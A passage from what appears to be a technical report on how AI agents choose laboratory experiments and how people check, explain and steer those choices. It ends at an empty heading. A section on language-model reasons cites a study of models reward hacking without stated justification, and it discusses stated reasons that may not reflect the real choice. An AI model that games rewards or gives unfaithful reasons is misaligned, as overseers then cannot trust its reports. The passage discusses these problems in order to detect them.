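| 1 | 90% | −0.420 | +0.531 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −0.049 | +0.426 |
| 0.185 | 60% | +0.029 | +0.205 |

The last column shows how much information caution loses when the model was right. Halving the learning rate loses a fifth of it, and cutting the rate to 0.185 loses about three fifths.

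Barlas and colleagues use the same loss to choose the experiments. Their score, the Gibbs expected information gain, averages how far each possible result would move the agent's beliefs, and gives less weight to results that look like contamination. With one of their losses, the weight of a result y is

r(y) = ω (1 + (y − γ)² / c²)^(−1/2)

where γ is the expected result and c sets how quickly the weight drops. If the agent expects a yield of 50% and c is 10 points, a reading of 80% gets about a third of the full weight.

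Discounting the 80% result is useful if it came from a bubble in the tube, but if it came from a remarkable new recipe, the agent will be slow to notice its best result. An existing rule for setting c made this delay worse in short campaigns, because c shrank before the agent had learned what to expect, and good data then looked like outliers. Barlas and colleagues instead shrink c on a fixed schedule, which requires choosing three settings.

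The standard and generalised methods were compared on four simulated problems. In one, the agent had 30 experiments to find two hidden signal sources. With clean data, the two methods did about equally well. In one example with corrupted readings, the standard method searched in the wrong places and failed to find the sources, while the generalised method found both. When the only error was a slightly wrong noise model, the standard method still worked.

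In another problem, the agent chose when to take five measurements of a drug in the body. The generalised method learned more slowly than standard design when the model was right, but was often the best when the model was wrong. It also did better than an agent that updated cautiously but chose experiments in the standard way, so part of the benefit came from the choice of experiments. However, one version with a low learning rate got worse as it collected more data.

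These results probably overstate how well the method works. Barlas and colleagues picked a low learning rate for the drug problem partly because they knew that half the readings in one scenario could be outliers. A laboratory wouldn't know that, and they say there is still no way to choose the rate for experimental design. They also tested the method only against outliers and wrong noise models. In their straight-line problem, most methods still chose points at the ends of the range, so cautious learning doesn't by itself stop an agent from getting stuck repeating the same queries.

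### Designing against the worst case

In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar update from a different starting point. They treat design as a game in which the experimenter chooses how to experiment, and an opponent then chooses the process that generates the results so that the experimenter learns as little as possible. An unrestricted opponent would make every result pure noise, so they limit it to processes within a set distance of the experimenter's model.

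They prove that the best response to the worst case is to raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. This is the calculation in the table, with α in place of ω, so it has the same price if the model was right. The proof also gives a score for choosing experiments. When α is close to 1, the score is approximately

EIG(x) − ½(1 − α) × Var[ log p(θ | y, x) − log p(θ) ]

with natural logarithms throughout. The second term penalises experiments whose benefit is erratic. According to the agent's model, test X adds 0.85 bits to the log score nine times in ten and takes away 2.32 bits the other time. An experiment that reliably added 0.531 bits would have the same expected gain and no penalty.

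In simulations by Abdulsamad and colleagues, the agent's model underestimated how variable the results were. The standard posterior was badly overconfident, with ranges that contained the true value much less often than they should have. Lowering α brought that frequency closer to the stated level, but how much it improved the estimates depended on the problem. In a test comparing two versions of something, such as a web page, lowering α cut the typical error by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071. In a straight-line problem, it cut the error by only 4%, from 0.257 to 0.247, when the agent chose its designs well, but by about a third when designs were chosen at random.

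In Abdulsamad and colleagues' comparison of two versions, the standard method put 41 of the 100 subjects in one group and 59 in the other. When α was about 0.15 or lower, the worst-case method put all 100 in one group. This allocation should worry an overseer, because anyone who wanted to know which version was better would have no data on one of them. Even so, the worst-case method's estimates had a lower average error than the standard method's at every α tested except the lowest. Abdulsamad and colleagues warn that worst-case designs may be too conservative, and they describe α as a subjective choice about how far to trust the model. A person should therefore check what the agent would do at a given α before approving that value.

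The worst-case score is also hard to estimate, so the agent may again pick a design because of an error in its estimate. The proposed remedy is to choose designs at random, with higher probabilities for those that score well. In a ten-variable simulation with 256 outer draws, this method's average shortfall from the best design was 0.018, compared with 0.282 for an optimiser that committed to a single design. As with Thompson sampling, the software has to save the random draw that selects the design.

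### Ranges built from past errors

Conformal prediction corrects a model's error ranges without changing the model. In the simplest version, the agent has made 19 predictions, and the laboratory has recorded how far each one was from the result. The agent takes the 18th smallest of those errors and predicts that the next result will be within that distance of its estimate. The range will contain the result with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%, even if the model is badly wrong, but a worse model will have wider ranges.

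The guarantee needs the 20 experiments to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. An agent that chooses the 20th experiment because of the first 19 breaks this condition. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the usual correction, which gives each past error the weight

w(x) = p′(x) / p(x)

Here p′(x) is how likely the agent is to choose a design like x now, and p(x) is how likely such a design was when the laboratory collected the data. Errors on designs similar to the next one therefore count for more.

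Stanton and colleagues built this correction into the search. Their software estimates the weights and steers the agent towards regions where the corrected ranges should hold. In the test with 20 variables, the corrected ranges contained the results at close to the stated rate, on old data and on newly chosen designs. The search improved its results about as quickly as the standard method did, and in two tests with a wrong noise model it found better solutions with fewer experiments than methods designed for that problem. Coverage also improved when they replayed data on small molecules that bind to a dopamine receptor.

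Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage proof doesn't apply to data an agent chose itself, so the evidence for the method is experimental. The promised rate is also an average over designs, so the ranges can be too narrow for unfamiliar recipes and too wide for familiar ones and still be right 90% of the time overall. In these tests, the method made the search little or no worse when the model was right, though it took more computation. Because the method favors regions near existing data, it could still delay finding a good recipe far from that data.

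Conformal ranges can also be awkward to optimise. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) reports that one version that keeps the guarantee for exchangeable data produces predictions that change in steps, which limits its direct use in Bayesian optimisation. The paper proposes keeping the Gaussian process's mean and fitting a smooth curve to its past errors instead.

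### Checking calibration during a campaign

A laboratory can check calibration by recording the agent's prediction before each run. The record should contain the experiment's design, the predicted result, a range and the probability the agent gives to that range, in a file the agent can't change afterwards. The overseer then counts how often the range contains the result and compares this with the recorded probabilities, which takes no knowledge of Bayesian statistics.

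A short campaign can reveal large errors in the agent's uncertainty but not small ones. Suppose the agent gives a 90% range for the result of each of 20 runs, and the overseer raises an alarm if five or more results fall outside their ranges. A well-calibrated agent triggers the alarm 4% of the time. An agent whose ranges really contain 60% of results triggers it 95% of the time, but one whose ranges contain 80% triggers it only 37% of the time.

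The count should include repeat runs, because single runs of test X don't reveal the agent's overconfidence. The agent correctly expects half of the single runs to be positive. But if the laboratory runs the test twice on each of 20 samples, the agent will expect about 16 pairs of results to agree, and only about 10 will.

The overseer should also keep separate counts for runs the agent chose and runs chosen another way. In the temperature example, the agent's own choices would pass every check, however many were made, but a single run at 60 °C would return about 70% where the agent expected 32%, an error more than nine times the measurement noise.

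Random choice is the simplest way to get such runs, though it catches widespread errors much more reliably than narrow ones. If an agent picks five of a campaign's 50 experiments at random, and its model is badly wrong over 30% of the permitted range, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will land in that region. If the model is badly wrong over only 5% of the range, the chance is 23%.

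To find a narrow error, it is better to choose a run that tests a particular suspicion. A chemist who suspects a curve can add one as a rival model and run the experiment with the highest EDI. A curve that agrees with the straight line at both ends differs from it most in the middle, so the score is highest at 60 °C. If the model was right, the reserved runs use up to a tenth of the budget, but the agent still learns from the results.

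When the check fails, the overseer shouldn't rely on the agent's scores until someone repairs the model. Rainforth and colleagues accept that simple rules of thumb can be better than Bayesian design when nobody can build an accurate model. In a laboratory, that could mean going back to experiments spaced evenly across the range. A failed check is more urgent if the agent also uses its error ranges to decide which experiments are safe.

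### When the probabilities come from a language model

In some hybrid systems, such as the 20 Questions player, a language model supplies the probabilities and a formula uses them to choose what to do next. If the model assigns 90% when it should assign 60%, the system would have the same problem as the agent with test X.

*SciPredict* (2026) asked leading language models to predict the results of real experiments in the natural sciences, without web search. It found severe calibration failures on every measure of reliability it used. The models couldn't tell which results they could predict, whereas human experts were right on 80% of the questions they judged feasible to predict and on 5% of those they judged infeasible.

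When an agent chooses experiments, its ability to recognize what it doesn't know may matter more than its accuracy. An agent that predicts badly will still pick useful experiments if it has this ability. Without it, the agent will run experiments whose results it could have predicted and skip the ones that would have surprised it. The benchmark dates from April 2026, so the newest models may do better, but a laboratory shouldn't assume that they do.

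Useful suggestions from an agent aren't evidence that its probabilities are well calibrated. Xu and colleagues make this point about BioDiscoveryAgent, a system in which a language model proposes genes to test. The system improved predictions on several datasets, which shows that its proposals were useful. To show that its uncertainty was calibrated, someone would have to compare its recorded probabilities with results it hadn't seen.

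A laboratory can use its own records to correct a model's stated confidence. If predictions the model made with 90% confidence have come true 60% of the time over the last hundred runs, the software can use 60% instead when choosing experiments. This works only while the new experiments resemble the old ones, so a campaign that moves into new chemistry needs a new record.

### When the data are wrong

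Even a good model goes wrong if the record doesn't match what happened, for example because the robot didn't carry out the experiment the agent asked for.

In a hypothetical example from Xu and colleagues, an agent tells a robot to dispense 200 microlitres of liquid. The robot delivers 200 half the time, and the reaction works, but otherwise it delivers 188 and the reaction fails. If the agent knows only the command, it will correctly conclude that the command works half the time, but it may attribute the failures to randomness in the chemistry. It would then be treating the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though weighing the dispensed liquid could remove it. The 50% success rate would also be wrong for any robot that dispenses more reliably.

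Delivery errors happen in physical laboratories. Xu and colleagues report that a common kind of automated pipette fails to accurately transfer liquids more than about 100 times as viscous as water. In one study, software that tuned the pipetting speeds reduced the error to within 5% for liquids up to about 1,275 times as viscous as water, though only on the pipettes it was tested with.

A failed preparation can do more lasting harm if the software records it as an infeasible design, meaning one that can't work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a recipe is impossible, and a 20% chance that any preparation fails for an unrelated reason, such as a blocked tube. After one failure, the probability that the recipe is impossible should rise to

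0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

After a second, independent failure, the probability should be 74%. If a camera shows that the tube was blocked, the probability should stay at 10%. But an agent whose records have no category for failed preparations will put it at 100% after the first failure.

Many constrained searches multiply a design's score by the probability that it is feasible, so this recipe now scores zero. The agent never tries it again and can't get the result that would correct the mistake. A surrogate model also extends the mistake to similar recipes. The 180° entries in the droplet campaign were a milder case of this problem on a physical machine.

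Deleting the failures causes a different error. Suppose a recipe yields 20% half the time and 60% the other half, for an average of 40%. If the instrument fails to give a usable reading for half of the low yields, deleting those runs raises the average to 47%. The agent will overrate the recipe, and more runs won't correct the error.

Xu and colleagues recommend keeping every attempt in the record and labeling it valid positive, valid negative, inconclusive, execution failure, or censored. A censored result is a valid one that the instrument can only place within a range, such as "below the detection limit". The agent can then learn about the chemistry from the valid results and about the robot from the execution failures.

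The software that assigns the labels can be wrong too, so someone has to check them. A laboratory can test the software by deliberately introducing faults to see which ones it catches, and by having a person audit randomly chosen runs. The right follow-up depends on the suspected fault. A blank sample reveals contamination, a balance shows how much liquid the robot delivered, and a reference sample shows whether the instrument has drifted. Measuring the same sample again won't help if it was prepared badly, and repeating the synthesis wastes material if the instrument only needed recalibrating.

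## Explaining to a person why an experiment was chosen

An overseer can't judge an experiment from its design alone. Rerunning an experiment with twice the oxidant could be a decisive test, a wasted run or a hazard, depending on its purpose and the alternatives. An agent that chooses experiments with an explicit score already has most of this information, so its software only has to record it.

### What a proposal should contain

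In the earlier oxidant example, the agent wants to double the oxidant to find out why a yield was disappointing. With invented costs and alternatives, its proposal might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the oxidant run out (50%) or does the catalyst break down under the lamp (50%)? |
| Experiment | Same recipe, twice the oxidant |
| Predictions | A better yield has a 90% chance if the oxidant runs out and 20% if the catalyst breaks down, so 55% overall |
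| If the yield improves | Oxidant explanation rises to 82%; next, find the smallest amount of oxidant that works |
| If it doesn't | Oxidant explanation falls to 11%; next, try to protect the catalyst |
| Expected information gain | 0.40 bits |
| Best alternatives | Add fresh catalyst halfway through: 0.46 bits, $90. Halve the lamp's brightness: 0.24 bits, $12 |
| Cost | One run, 20 minutes, $12 |
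| Hazard | Up to twice the heat if all the oxidant reacts; a chemist should confirm that the tube can take it |

The listed alternatives show that the agent passed over a more informative test because it costs over seven times as much. An overseer with money to spare might prefer that test, but they wouldn't know about it if the proposal listed only the chosen experiment.

A chemist can also challenge the predictions. Suppose they think extra oxidant would often improve the yield even if the catalyst were breaking down, so the 20% should be 50%. The information gain from adding oxidant then drops to 0.15 bits, and dimming the lamp becomes the better test at the same price. The two tests are equally informative when the figure is about 37%. Software can calculate such break-even points and print them beside the predictions, so the chemist can see which assumptions matter most.

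One more entry for a result that neither explanation predicts would help. If the yield collapsed, the most likely cause might be a blocked tube or a side reaction, but an agent that recognises only "better" and "not better" would count the collapse as strong evidence that the catalyst breaks down.

The same format works in a search for the best recipe, where the question is whether a design will beat the best result so far. If the best yield so far is 70%, the proposal for the earlier design, with its predicted yield of 62 ± 16%, would list a 31% chance of a new best. But if the design has eight variables, the overseer may also want to know which of them made it attractive.

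### Splitting a score among the variables

*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) presents ShapleyBO, a method that uses Shapley values from game theory to explain why an experiment was chosen. Shapley values divide a team's payoff among its players according to how much each adds. ShapleyBO treats the variables as the players and the acquisition score as the payoff.

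Let v(S) be the average score when the variables in the set S take the proposed values and the others vary over their ranges. With p variables, the share of variable j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. This is the average amount that j adds to the score over all the orders in which someone could fix the variables.

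Suppose a design has only two variables, temperature and concentration, and the agent uses the upper confidence bound with κ = 2, so that the score is the predicted yield plus twice its standard deviation:

| Variables fixed at the proposed values | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 12 | 74 |
| Temperature | 58 | 12 | 82 |
| Concentration | 52 | 15 | 82 |
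| Both | 62 | 16 | 94 |

Temperature adds 8 points if it is fixed first and 12 if it is fixed second, so its share is the average, 10 points. Concentration's share is also 10, and together they account for the 20 points by which the proposal beats the average design.

Because the score is a sum, the software can split each share in the same way. Of temperature's 10 points, 9 come from a higher predicted yield and 1 from greater uncertainty. For concentration, 3 come from yield and 7 from uncertainty. The agent therefore chose the temperature mainly for its higher predicted yield and the concentration mainly because its effect is uncertain. A chemist who already knows what happens at that concentration could make the run unnecessary.

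Rodemann and colleagues also apply the method to a score that penalises noisy designs. They test it on an artificial function in which the noise depends mostly on the first variable and the underlying value mostly on the second. As expected, avoiding noise accounted for most of the first variable's share and almost none of the second's. They also separate out some of the uncertainty that comes from choosing the wrong model, but so far only for designs with a single variable.

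Shapley values can mislead an overseer because they compare the proposal with an average design, whereas the overseer usually wants to know why the agent preferred it to the runner-up. If both designs use the same temperature, temperature may have a large Shapley value in each and still have played no part in the choice between them. Subtracting the runner-up's Shapley values from the proposal's would help.

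Shares can also hide combinations. If two reagents raise the predicted yield by 12 points together but do nothing separately, each gets 6 points, the same as if each added 6 points on its own. The shares describe the surrogate model even when it is wrong. They would have accurately explained why the straight-line agent kept returning to 40 °C and 80 °C, but would not have shown that the best temperature lay between them.

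### A team with a simulated person

Rodemann and colleagues used a simulated person to test whether Shapley values help someone decide when to overrule an optimiser. The data came from 15 healthy volunteers who had lifted a light load while wearing a soft robotic suit that supports the back. The volunteers had compared pairs of settings, where each setting specified how much the suit helps with lifting and with lowering. From their answers, the researchers estimated how much each volunteer would like any setting, and used those estimates as the truth in the simulation.

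A second optimiser simulated the person. It started with 90 data points, compared with 3 for the main optimiser, and it replaced a proposal with a setting of its own when the Shapley values differed too much from the usual pattern in its data. For example, if lifting had usually mattered three times as much as lowering, it accepted only proposals in which the ratio of the two was between 1.5 and 6.

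In 40 simulated ten-experiment campaigns per volunteer, this team did better than the optimiser alone, the simulated person alone, a team that intervened on a fixed schedule, and a team that compared the proposed settings instead of their Shapley values. It came first for all 15 volunteers, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10. When the simulated person started with far less data, the optimiser alone beat every team.

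The experiment shows that Shapley values contain information that can improve the timing of an intervention. It doesn't show that people can use them, because the simulated person calculated ratios exactly and never got tired or misread a chart. In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) built a related system that explains its candidates at every round and tried it with people designing batteries.

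### Rules that summarise the good regions

An engineer who takes over at the end of a campaign may care less about any single experiment than about which recipes work and how far they can change the settings. *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2024) introduces a method for this situation called TNTRules (Tune-No-Tune Rules). It produces a ranked list of rules such as "if the temperature is 60–70 °C and the time is 10–15 minutes, the yield will be 62–74%", with a chart of which settings to adjust and which to leave alone.

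The program draws designs evenly from the whole search space and gets the surrogate model's prediction for each. It groups similar designs, and keeps groups separate if merging them would make the predicted results vary too much. It then turns each group into a rule, using the smallest and largest values of each variable as the limits. The rule's predicted result ranges from the lowest μ − 2s to the highest μ + 2s in the group. The program then ranks the rules and drops the less useful ones.

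Because a rule limits each setting separately, it can allow bad combinations of settings. Suppose a reaction works at 60 °C for 30 minutes, 70 °C for 20 minutes or 80 °C for 10 minutes, because hotter mixtures need less time. A rule covering all three would allow 60–80 °C and 10–30 minutes. That includes 80 °C for 30 minutes, which might ruin the product. The rule's stated yield comes only from designs in the group, so it may not apply there. The ranking gives a rule a lower score if many designs within its limits break it, but that doesn't guarantee that every recipe within the limits is good.

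TNTRules also assumes that the surrogate model fits well enough. A similar rule made from the earlier straight-line model would predict a yield of about 28–36% anywhere between 40 °C and 80 °C, although the reaction yields 70% at 60 °C. A short, definite rule is easier to believe than a page of predictions, so an error in the model may be harder to notice.

In computational tests on artificial functions and machine-learning settings, TNTRules scored better on accuracy and completeness than three other rule-making methods. Those scores don't measure whether the rules help a person make better decisions.

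### Better decisions or only more trust

In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) tested TNTRules explanations with 213 people online. Participants tried to soft-boil an egg in a virtual cooker with up to six adjustable settings, such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An optimiser recommended settings that were nearly right, and participants had five tries to correct them. After each try they learned whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect.

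Each participant cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. A third of the participants got a bar chart, a third got a rule, and a third got a sentence or two that GPT-4 had written from the rule. With explanations, the success rate rose from 29% to 54%, and participants needed fewer tries and found the task less mentally demanding. There was no significant difference between the three formats.

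This is weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions than it looks, for two reasons. First, participants always cooked the eggs without explanations before the eggs with them, so some of the improvement could be practice. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to limit this, but they had no group that cooked all six eggs without help. Second, the explanations narrowed down the answer. For an ostrich egg, the optimiser recommended a starting temperature of 32 °C when the right one was 34 °C, and the explanation suggested a range of 32–34 °C. A list of ranges might have helped just as much without an explanation of where they came from.

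Trust also rose, from an average total score of 58.6 to 61.2 on a standard questionnaire. People said they understood the recommendations and the cooker better, but their scores on the questionnaire's scale for understanding and predictability didn't improve. Because all the explanations were useful, the study can't show whether people would have noticed a bad one.

An overseer has to decide whether to let an experiment go ahead. A laboratory could test whether explanations help with this decision by giving chemists 20 proposals, five of which contain a planted error, such as an impossible volume or a prediction that contradicts known chemistry. Only half the chemists would see the explanations. If they approved more of the good proposals and fewer of the bad ones than the other chemists did, the explanations would have improved their decisions. If they approved more of both, the explanations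 would mostly have increased their trust.

### Choosing experiments that explain the chemistry

An explanation added afterwards can only describe what the agent already knows, but an agent can also choose experiments whose results will make sense to a chemist. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not Just Faster but Smarter* (2026) describes such a campaign, run with the chemical company BASF, to turn propane into propylene, a raw material for plastics. The team looked for promoters, which are substances added to a catalyst to improve it.

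The design space contained more than 10¹³ combinations of promoters. With fewer than 50 physical experiments, the team found a catalyst better than the current industry reference. They also identified what individual promoters contributed, and found promoters that worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. The institute says earlier studies missed these combinations. It calls the approach "gray-box", between an opaque optimiser and a fully understood model.

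The choice of experiments matters here because a good result doesn't show which ingredients produced it. Suppose a catalyst gives a yield of 20% without promoters, 25% with promoter A, 25% with promoter B and 45% with both. The interaction between them is

45 − 25 − 25 + 20 = 15 points

which nobody could calculate from the best recipe alone. An agent interested only in the yield might go straight to the combination and have no reason to test A or B separately. Those extra runs pay for the explanation.

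Ten possible promoters have 10 individual effects and 45 pairwise interactions. Fewer than 50 experiments can't estimate all of these separately, so any analysis has to assume that most of them are small. The estimated interactions indicate which promoters work together, but not what happens on the catalyst's surface. A chemist could use them to choose the next materials to study, but would need other experiments to establish a mechanism.

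The same group's previous campaign shows how people can use this sort of result. It covered about 20,000 combinations (Fritz Haber Institute, *Fast Learning Collaboration with BasCat leads to Discovery of a New Catalytic*, 2024). *Systematic exploration of a multi promoter catalyst composition space with limited experiments* (Kunkel, 2024) reports that fewer than 100 experiments, run in batches, were enough to find a competitive catalyst and learn which promoters helped or hurt its yield and lifetime. Running in batches let the team test hypotheses and change the design space based on what they had learned, whereas an ordinary optimiser would have kept searching the original space.

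A surrogate model can also be readable from the start. DPG's *Catalysis and surface reactions* (2026), a conference programme from the German Physical Society, describes a system that chooses experiments by expected information gain and builds an equation for a reaction's rate. Its results for the oxidation of carbon monoxide on platinum showed that the equation needed a nonlinear term to capture the point at which carbon monoxide stops blocking the catalyst. A chemist can inspect that term directly, just as they can inspect the equations in Model Discovery Agent.

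Interpretable models usually need someone to choose the right inputs. In *Interpretable Bayesian Optimization for Catalyst Discovery*, Nair, Foppa and Scheffler point out that most Bayesian optimisation relies on knowing a few physical properties that determine performance, but these are typically unknown for catalysts. They propose a method that adapts its description of the materials instead.

### Comparing the plan with what happened

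Even a well-explained choice of experiment can produce a misleading result if the robot runs a different experiment from the one chosen. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system at Google that keeps the evidence an overseer would need to notice the difference. VERID maintains a digital model of the laboratory, including the contents of every well in a sample plate, and saves its state before, during and after each block of a protocol. It also saves video from above and from the side, instrument readings, and a log that links each line of code to the robot's commands and the matching video frames. All of these records share one clock.

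If the yield in well C3 looks wrong, a reviewer can find the line of code that filled the well, watch the pipette carry it out, and see the system's estimate of how much liquid the well held.

In one physical test, an agent had to dilute four dyes, halving the concentration at each step. For three of the dyes, each step diluted them by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. The agent suggested that the robot hadn't mixed the liquids enough. A human operator compared the side-view video with the log and the shape of the wells, and found that dense dye was collecting at the bottom, where the robot drew its next sample, and that some pipette tips were pressing against the floor of the well and getting blocked. The agent changed the protocol to keep the tips 1.5 mm above the floor and mix through the full depth. The average dilution factors then rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

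Repeating the original protocol would have reproduced the error. In a second test, an agent found a similar fault itself. One of eight pipette channels seemed to deliver too little dye. The agent swapped the channels' roles and showed that the other seven were delivering too much, because dye from an earlier mixing step had stuck to their tips.

These tests used only coloured water, and Delley and colleagues didn't compare reviewers who had the records with reviewers who didn't. The operator used the records to find a fault the agent had missed, but the tests don't show how often people would find such faults or how long it would take. At 600 mixtures a day, nobody could watch all the video, so a laboratory would have to reserve full reviews for surprising results, failed runs and a random sample of the rest.

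### Reasons written by a language model

The agent's first explanation of the dye problem was plausible but incomplete. A language model's stated reason for choosing an experiment can also be sound chemistry that did not influence the choice. An overseer who checks only the chemistry will miss this, and may then correct the stated reason and find that the agent keeps choosing the same experiments.

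The closest evidence from experiment selection is the shuffled-results test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about as many useful genes with false feedback as with true feedback. If a model in that position cited the previous round's results to justify choosing a gene, the overseer would have little reason to think those results had improved the choice. But Gupta and colleagues counted hits and didn't compare the models' written reasons with their selections, so the test doesn't measure how often the reasons were false.

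Thaman's study of shortcuts in computing tasks is more encouraging about reading a model's reasoning, since the models explicitly justified 72% of their reward hacking. But the other 28% had no explicit justification, and a written justification for a shortcut doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning was accurate.

A laboratory can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose an agent proposes 60 °C "because the run at 55 °C improved the yield". Software then prompts the agent for the next experiment 20 times with the true record and 20 times with the 55 °C result replaced by a poor one. If the agent picks 60 °C 18 times with the true record and 4 times with the altered one, the result clearly affects the choice. If it instead picks 60 °C 17 times with the altered record, the stated reason probably wasn't needed. The reason could still have played a part, because the agent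 might have had two good reasons, each sufficient by itself. The test takes many extra model calls but no laboratory time.

The problem is smaller if the language model only puts a calculation into words. In the egg study, GPT-4 rewrote rules that another program had produced, and the researchers checked its sentences against the original rules. A hybrid such as BED-LLM could have its scores put into words in the same way. Software could then compare every number in the text with the log before the overseer saw it. The language model supplies the hypotheses and probabilities itself, so the reasons for them would still need checking.

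### The case for a simpler rule

If an overseer needs Shapley values, rules and a written summary to follow a selection method, it may be better to use one they can follow without such aids. A fixed grid is the clearest example. In their review of earlier work, Chakraborty and colleagues also mention allowing only candidates that seem reasonable to people, such as settings close to ones already tried or halfway between them. The halfway rule would have sent the straight-line agent to 60 °C, where it would have discovered its mistake.

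Whether a simple method is worth the extra experiments depends on how many it needs. If a complex method needs 40 runs and the overseer spends ten minutes on each explanation, the explanations take 400 minutes. Suppose a fixed plan needs 50 runs and one hour of review. The complex method saves ten runs but takes 340 more minutes of the overseer's time, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding a run is worth more than 34 minutes of that time. If the fixed plan needed 240 runs, six times as many as the complex method, the threshold would be only 1.7 minutes per run. Adesiji and colleagues found a median sixfold advantage for adaptive methods over their reference strategies, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that a simple plan will be only slightly slower.

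An agent can also keep its complex score but accept a slightly lower-scoring experiment that is more familiar. For example, it could run whichever design within 5% of the top score is most like an earlier experiment. In the earlier table of acquisition scores, the middle design had the highest expected improvement, 3.16, and the near design had 3.05, so the agent would pick the near design. The expected improvement would be 3.5% lower, but the overseer could compare the experiment with one they had already seen. Over a whole campaign, this rule would favour familiar regions, so the laboratory would still need to set aside some runs for unfamiliar ones.

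## How people steer the search

If an overseer rejects a proposed experiment and does nothing else, most agents will propose it again. A rejection isn't a result, so the surrogate model's predictions stay the same and the same design still has the highest score. To steer a search, a person has to change something in the calculation that picks the next experiment. There are six places to do it:

| What the person changes | Effect on the calculation |
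|---|---|
| The objective | Every result so far gets a new score, and the software refits the surrogate model |
| The prior | Some designs start with a better predicted result or a higher acquisition score |
| The search region | The software compares fewer designs, or more |
| The exploration weight | κ in μ + κs goes up or down |
| The choice of candidate | The person picks from a short list instead of the software taking the top score |
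| The label on an odd result | The surrogate model ignores a measurement or gives it less weight |

A small change to the objective's weights can redirect a campaign. Suppose yield counts for 90% of the objective and speed for 10%, both on a scale of 0 to 100. A recipe with a yield of 70 and a speed of 20 scores 65.0, and one with a yield of 62 and a speed of 90 scores 64.8. If the overseer changes the weights to 80% and 20%, the scores become 60.0 and 67.6, so the second recipe now ranks first. Changing the exploration weight can affect the choice just as much, as the earlier table of acquisition scores showed.

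The six ways of steering differ most in whether later results can correct a person's mistake. If a chemist wrongly tells the agent that low temperatures are best, poor results at low temperatures will eventually outweigh the advice. If the chemist instead removes high temperatures from the search region, the agent will never run the experiments that would reveal the mistake. A mistaken objective is even harder to notice, because the agent uses it to score every result.

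### Learning from comparisons

In an early method called πBO, an expert estimates the probability that each design is the best one. The method raises that probability to the power γ/t, where t is the round number, and multiplies the design's acquisition score by the result. With γ = 10, a probability of 0.1 cuts a design's score to 10% in round 10 but only to 79% in round 100. The probabilities are hard to get, since few chemists could write one down for every setting of eight variables.

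CoExBO, the system that Adachi and colleagues tried with battery researchers, asks the expert an easier question by showing two designs and asking which looks better. It starts with 10 random experiments and 100 random comparisons. It fits a Gaussian process to the expert's answers to estimate how strongly the expert would favour each design over the others. The estimate has a wide error range where the answers were few or inconsistent.

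The software then converts this preference into the units of the experiment's result, which gives each design a mean μₑ and a variance vₑ, and combines them with the surrogate model's mean μ and variance s²:

σₑ² = vₑ + γt²s²

w = s² / (s² + σₑ²)

μ_c = wμₑ + (1 − w)μ

s_c² = s²σₑ² / (s² + σₑ²)

The weight w is the expert's share of the combined prediction. It is small when the expert's preferences are uncertain, and the term γt² makes it shrink as the campaign goes on. Suppose the surrogate predicts 60 ± 10 for a design and the expert's preferences translate to 80 ± 10. With γ = 0.01, the value Adachi and colleagues used, and the surrogate's range held constant, the result is:

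| Round | Expert's weight | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70 ± 7 |
| 10 | 33% | 67 ± 8 |
| 50 | 4% | 61 ± 10 |

In round 1, the chemist's and the model's predictions are 20 points apart, yet the combined range is narrower than either of their ranges. The formula always narrows the range, so disagreement between the two never increases the uncertainty it reports.

In each round, CoExBO offers two candidates, one with the highest upper confidence bound according to the surrogate alone and one with the highest according to the combined prediction. The expert sees both with an explanation based on Shapley values and picks one for the laboratory to run. This choice becomes another comparison for the preference model. After the result comes in, the software estimates the probability that the expert chose correctly.

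### What "no harm" means

Adachi and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee. Even if the expert is always wrong, the search's shortfall from the best design becomes the same as that of an ordinary upper confidence bound search as the number of rounds grows without limit. The proof assumes a finite set of designs and a surrogate whose error bands contain the true value for every design, so it doesn't cover a badly misspecified model, such as the straight line fitted to a curved reaction.

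The guarantee also has little bearing on short campaigns. In the example, a mistaken expert still has a third of the weight in round 10, and many laboratories can't run much more than 50 rounds. Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that performance may fall behind the ordinary search in the short term. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026), which reuses their decay term, states that "no-harm" refers only to long-run behaviour.

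The decay phases out good advice as fast as bad advice. When the expert is right, the proof gives a tighter limit on the shortfall, but with the numbers above, this limit is 71% of the ordinary one in the first round and 98% by round 51.

In simulations with an artificial expert, CoExBO beat the alternatives on four of five test functions. The expert's help made little difference on the fifth, which has a single peak. When the researchers reversed the expert's choices, the results were within the margin of error of an ordinary search. For a campaign of 100 rounds, that finding is more reassuring than the proof.

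In the battery test, four real researchers looked for the electrolyte mixture that conducts ions best, first in a well-known system of four ingredients and then in one that none of them had worked with. With explanations, they reached a given accuracy 2.8 times as fast as the ordinary search on one problem and 12.5 times as fast on the other (12.5 times as fast means, for example, 4 experiments instead of 50). Even without explanations, CoExBO was faster than the ordinary search, but explanations raised the share of correct choices. The test had only four people and two problems, so these multiples could easily change in a larger study. They also don't count the time spent on comparisons.

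### Instructions in plain language

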